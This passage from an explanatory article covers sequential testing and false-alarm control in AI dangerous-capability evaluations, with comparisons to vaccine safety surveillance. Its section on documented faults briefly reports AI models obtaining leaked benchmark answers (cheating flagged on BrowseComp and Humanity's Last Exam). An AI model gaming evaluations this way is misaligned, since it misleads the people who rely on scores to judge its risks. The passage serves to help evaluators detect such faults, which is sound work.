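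*Online* methods handle checkpoints that keep arriving. One simple rule starts with fractions γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to 1, and tests checkpoint j at the level

$$\alpha_j = \alpha\,\gamma_j\,(\text{number of earlier alarms} + 1)$$

The evaluators raise an alarm if the e-value for that checkpoint is at least 1/αⱼ. Each false alarm makes up at most 1/(earlier alarms + 1) of the final total, which exactly offsets the more generous level. A checkpoint at or below the threshold therefore adds at most αγⱼ to the expected share of false alarms, and all such checkpoints together add at most α. This bound holds even if the checkpoints share tasks.

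With α = 0.025 and fractions proportional to 1/j², the fourth checkpoint needs an e-value of about 1,053 if there have been no alarms, and 351 if there have been two. Before the first alarm, the levels are the same as in a plan that limits the chance of any false alarm, so the online rule doesn't help evaluators first detect a dangerous capability. Later, many correct alarms can make a false alarm at another checkpoint more likely.

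### Choosing by the error that matters

| Method | What it bounds | What evaluators must fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Group sequential test | Chance of a false alarm on one hypothesis at any planned or added look | Threshold, spending function, total number of tasks |
| E-process | Chance of a false alarm on one hypothesis at any time, with no planned end | Threshold and α; each bet before its result |
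| Closed test with averaged e-values | Chance of any false alarm in the family at any time | Family, thresholds and weights for the averages |
| Adaptive audit | Chance of falsely reporting a dangerous slice, and of falsely passing the audit | Threshold, minimum slice size, budget and α |
| Optstop | Width of the posterior range, unless it stops because the range has stopped shrinking; no false-alarm rate | Prior, target width and posterior probability |
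| Confidence sequence | Chance that any interval in the series misses the true rate | Error limit and what the rate measures; each bet and selection rule before its result |
| Shiryaev–Roberts change detection | Average number of tasks before a false alarm | Threshold, alarm value and each bet before its result |
| Online false discovery rate control | Expected share of alarms that are false | Target share and the series of fractions; each hypothesis before its results |

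## How many false alarms would come from chance?

The error limits described so far cover false alarms that come from luck in the draw of tasks or attempts. They don't cover faults in the measurement itself. Suppose a grading fault adds five points to every score on the cyber suite. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% then scores 25% on average, and a single test at the 0.025 level raises a false alarm this often:

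| Tasks | Sound grading | Grading that adds five points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% | 26% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 69% |
| 1,600 | 2.5% | 99.8% |

More tasks only make the false alarm more likely, because the fault effectively lowers the threshold to 15%. With enough tasks, every model above 15% triggers an alarm.

Corrections for multiple testing barely help against the grading fault. If evaluators apply a Bonferroni correction to tests on twelve separate slices of 200 tasks each, and the model is exactly at the threshold on all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 2.5% with sound grading but nearly 90% with the fault.

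Determining which cause matters more in practice requires data. The closest long record comes from vaccine safety, where analysts have tested for many possible side effects weekly for years.

### Weekly tests for side effects

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a joint project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health care organisations, links vaccinations to later diagnoses for more than nine million people a year. In 2005, it adopted *rapid cycle analysis*, which repeats its tests as new data arrive, usually every week. According to Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, one motive was an early rotavirus vaccine that greatly raised the risk of a bowel obstruction. More than 500,000 infants had received it before the manufacturer withdrew it.

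The analysts first used the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific risks. For one vaccine, the same data led them to opposite conclusions depending on whether they tested for a 20% increase in risk or a doubling. This can happen because data from a true 20% increase fit "no increase" better than "double the risk".

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, solved the problem with the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. It compares "no increase" with whichever increase fits the data best. If analysts expect E cases after vaccination and observe a larger number O, the statistic is

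$$LLR = O \ln\frac{O}{E} - (O - E)$$

and it is zero if O is at or below E. With 20 cases against 10 expected, it equals 3.86, which means that the data are about 48 times as likely if the risk has doubled as if it hasn't changed.

The analysts pick the best-fitting risk after seeing the data, so this ratio doesn't come from fair bets, as the money in an e-process does. They therefore need to set a maximum length of surveillance and calculate a boundary for it. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) describe a simple way to do this in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. Analysts simulate many surveillance periods with a harmless vaccine, then choose the lowest boundary that the statistic exceeds, at any look, in no more than 5% of those periods.

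### What became of ten signals

Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) reviewed three years of this work in *Active Surveillance for Adverse Events*. The Datalink monitored five vaccines, each for five to seven outcomes chosen beforehand. Ten signals appeared, of which nine were spurious and one led to a change in national vaccination policy.

The causes of the spurious signals included imprecise background rates, changes over time in how common a condition was or how doctors coded it, unsuitable comparison groups, other differences between groups, miscoded medical records, and chance. A rough calculation suggests that chance explains only a minority of the nine signals. Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 combinations. If each combination had a 5% chance of a false signal over its whole surveillance period, chance would produce between one and two false signals on average.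 If the tests were independent, the probability of nine or more would be below one in ten thousand. Several comparisons per outcome would raise these figures. Davis likewise says that investigators dismissed most of the nine fairly quickly because of data errors, confounding, coding changes or similar problems.

The confirmed signal was for a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Young children who received it had about twice the risk of a seizure, usually with fever, 7 to 10 days later, compared with children who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. The 95% interval for this ratio was 1.43 to 2.73. *The Vaccine Safety Datalink* (McNeil, Gee and colleagues) reports that a study sponsored by the manufacturer found nearly the same result with a different method. The CDC's advisory committee then dropped its preference for the combined vaccine.

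Measurement faults can also hide a real difference. When the Datalink's researchers tested their system on old data, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier trials had shown the opposite. Recorded seizures had risen over the years, most likely because the health plans had improved their data collection. Once the researchers adjusted for this trend, the result reversed.

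### Separating the two kinds of error

Schuemie and colleagues measured how much each kind of error contributes. They took 93 outcomes that a swine flu vaccine almost certainly doesn't cause, such as a bruised toe or hepatitis C, and tested each one monthly for nine months. Any signal on these *negative controls* is false. One design compared vaccinated people with rates from the previous year. The other compared each person's risk after vaccination with the same person's risk at other times. At an intended error rate of 5%, the share of outcomes with a false signal was:

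| Correction | Previous year's rates | Same people at other times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Repeated looks only (MaxSPRT) | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Measurement error only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the first design, correcting for repeated looks removed 9 of 26 false signals, while correcting for measurement error removed 16. The second design hardly needed either correction, probably because comparing people with themselves cancels many errors. With 93 outcomes, one signal equals about 1.1 percentage points, so the small differences in that column mean little.

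The correction for measurement error treats the unknown bias in a study as a draw from a normal distribution, and uses the negative controls to estimate its mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the study's estimate is β̂ and its ordinary standard error is s, the corrected statistic is

$$Z = \frac{\hat\beta - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

Evaluators could use the same formula. Suppose people had regraded many earlier suites and found grading errors that averaged zero, with a standard deviation of two points. A model that solves 99 of the 400 cyber tasks is 4.75 points above the threshold, and the sampling error is also two points. Z falls from 2.38 to 4.75/√(2² + 2²), or 1.68, so there is no alarm. Even with unlimited tasks, an alarm would require a score of at least 23.9%. The calculation assumes that the new suite's errors resemble the old ones. Schuemie and colleagues call the equivalent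 assumption in their own setting "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all.

### Testing a whole tree of outcomes

MaxSPRT follows a short list of outcomes that analysts choose beforehand, whereas a *tree-based scan statistic*, or TreeScan, searches far more widely. Analysts arrange diagnoses in a tree, with related conditions on the same branch, and test every branch for an excess of cases. In *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, for example, paralytic ileus (a failure of the bowel to move its contents) is a single leaf on the large branch of digestive diseases. TreeScan adjusts its p-values for the hundreds or thousands of overlapping groups.

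Analysts calculate the likelihood ratio for every branch and keep the highest. They then simulate many data sets with no real excess and compare the observed maximum with the maxima from the simulated sets. This resembles the correlation-based tests for nested slices, except that the simulation accounts for the overlaps. An excess on a large branch may come from a single leaf, as with an alarm on the whole cyber suite.

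A cyber suite with four skills at three levels of difficulty would have 17 branches: twelve small slices, four skills and the whole suite. A Bonferroni correction at 0.025 would require a Z of 2.97 on a branch. The twelve small slices alone require 2.86, so the simulated boundary would be between 2.86 and 2.97, only slightly lower than Bonferroni's. The difference would be larger for a tree with many levels, whose branches overlap more.

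Researchers now use tree scans widely. A 2026 review, *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, covers 44 studies, including 16 applications to vaccine safety. A tree scan adjusts for testing many branches in one analysis, but not for repeating the analysis. Four scans, each at the 0.025 level, could together have up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Evaluators who want to scan at every look can use the highest branch statistic to test the joint hypothesis, divide the allowed false-alarm probability among the looks with a spending function, and simulate all the looks together.

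### Where the comparison with vaccines fails

Evaluators shouldn't expect nine out of ten capability alarms to be spurious. Vaccine analysts can't choose who gets vaccinated, so they must estimate what would have happened without the vaccine, and several of the Datalink's false signals came from that estimate. AI evaluators instead compare a score with a fixed threshold, and they can rerun the experiment.

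Real alarms should also be more common in AI evaluations than in vaccine surveillance. A licensed vaccine has already passed clinical trials, so most of the outcomes on a surveillance list are unrelated to the vaccine. AI models keep improving, and many will eventually cross a given capability threshold.

In other respects, AI evaluations are harder than vaccine studies. A model may find a test's answers online, and its results depend on how skilfully researchers prompt it. Vaccine researchers can also settle a doubtful signal with a larger study of what happened to patients, but nobody wants to wait for evidence of actual harm from a model that might help someone build a weapon.

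### Documented faults in AI evaluations

Some known faults are tiny. In the weeks after Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, better detection of cheating led it to revise three scores:

| Benchmark | Original score | Revised score | Newly flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% | 3 |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 |
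| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 |

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. For the single agent, Anthropic marked the three flagged answers wrong. For the group of agents, it blocked the leaked solutions and reran the 11 problems, and 8 answers were still correct. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by nearly 0.9 points instead of 0.24, so a developer's choice of correction can affect the score more than the fault itself does.

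These revisions could not plausibly have changed a threshold decision, because neither benchmark measures a dangerous capability directly, and Anthropic's decision on automated AI research relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. On a borderline suite, the same number of flagged answers could change the decision. If three of the 99 successes on the cyber suite came from cheating, the corrected total would be 96, one short of the 97 needed at the last look.

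The same card reports a much larger discrepancy in the other direction. On one automated test of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental *scaffold* as with Anthropic's standard one. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. This discrepancy could have affected a decision, because some of the 16 employees thought the model might come close to fully replacing an entry-level researcher with a powerful enough scaffold, though none thought it could do so with current or near-future elicitation.

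The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold.

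Chance does not plausibly explain 12 successes in 12 runs. At 97.5% confidence, they imply a success rate above 73% on this network with this set-up. More runs would have raised that figure without revealing the error, because the error was the same in every run. The comparison between models is more robust, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same network. A fault that affects all the models equally distorts a comparison between them much less than a comparison with a fixed threshold.

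Whether the error could have changed a threshold decision depends on the other evidence. OpenAI defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The institute thinks its results support the Critical rating. If Zero Energy had been the only evidence, the error would have mattered, because a model that can spread through a network might not be able to break in from outside.

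But OpenAI's own preliminary results for Astra had already been too strong for the company to rule out the Critical level. According to Thesis9, its system card of 17 November then rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, two weeks before the institute published its results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also found a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, from 17% to 39% on hard challenges that use real software and hardware. Neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. Those results support the increase in ability more clearly than they support the Critical rating.

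### Checking an alarm

After an alarm, evaluators should first read the transcripts of the successful attempts. The cyber suite has only 99, so they can read them all and look for leaked answers, visible strings and unintended access. They should also check a sample of the failures for crashed servers and refusals. Individual cases can reveal what summary statistics miss. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, the first signal of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination came from case reports, and rapid cycle analyses later supported it.

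The next step is to have the results regraded, preferably by people who don't know the original grades. Vaccine researchers do something similar when they check diagnosis codes against patients' charts. McNeil and colleagues note that codes for intussusception, the bowel obstruction linked to the early rotavirus vaccine, are usually right, while those for narcolepsy are usually wrong. An automatic grader's reliability may likewise differ from slice to slice.

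Regraders should treat successes and failures alike, as when removing faulty tasks. If they reject 3 of the 99 successes, the alarm disappears, but if 2% of the 301 failures were really successes, correcting those would restore it.

Regrading also changes data that evaluators have already tested. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that sequential methods in drug and vaccine surveillance usually assume that data from earlier looks stay fixed. Regrading can add a false alarm when it raises an old score past its boundary, because the score gets another chance to cross, but withdrawing an alarm after regrading can't add one.

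Finally, evaluators should fix any faults they found and repeat the test on new tasks, ideally from a protected set. A signal can fade as more data come in. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) describes a fivefold increase in a rare nerve disorder early in the rollout of the shingles vaccine Shingrix. The increase did not persist as surveillance continued. Only six of the 18 rapid cycle studies the paper reviewed included a more rigorous follow-up of the signals.

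New tasks protect against luck, but reusing the old grader or set-up repeats its faults. If the grader has the fault that adds five points, a test on 200 new tasks would confirm a false alarm 43% of the time instead of 2.5%. Evaluators should therefore use a different grader and include some tasks that they have made impossible, since any success on those reveals a fault. They should also check the model's starting access before each run. For the next version of Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute plans to test models separately from outside the network and from an existing foothold.
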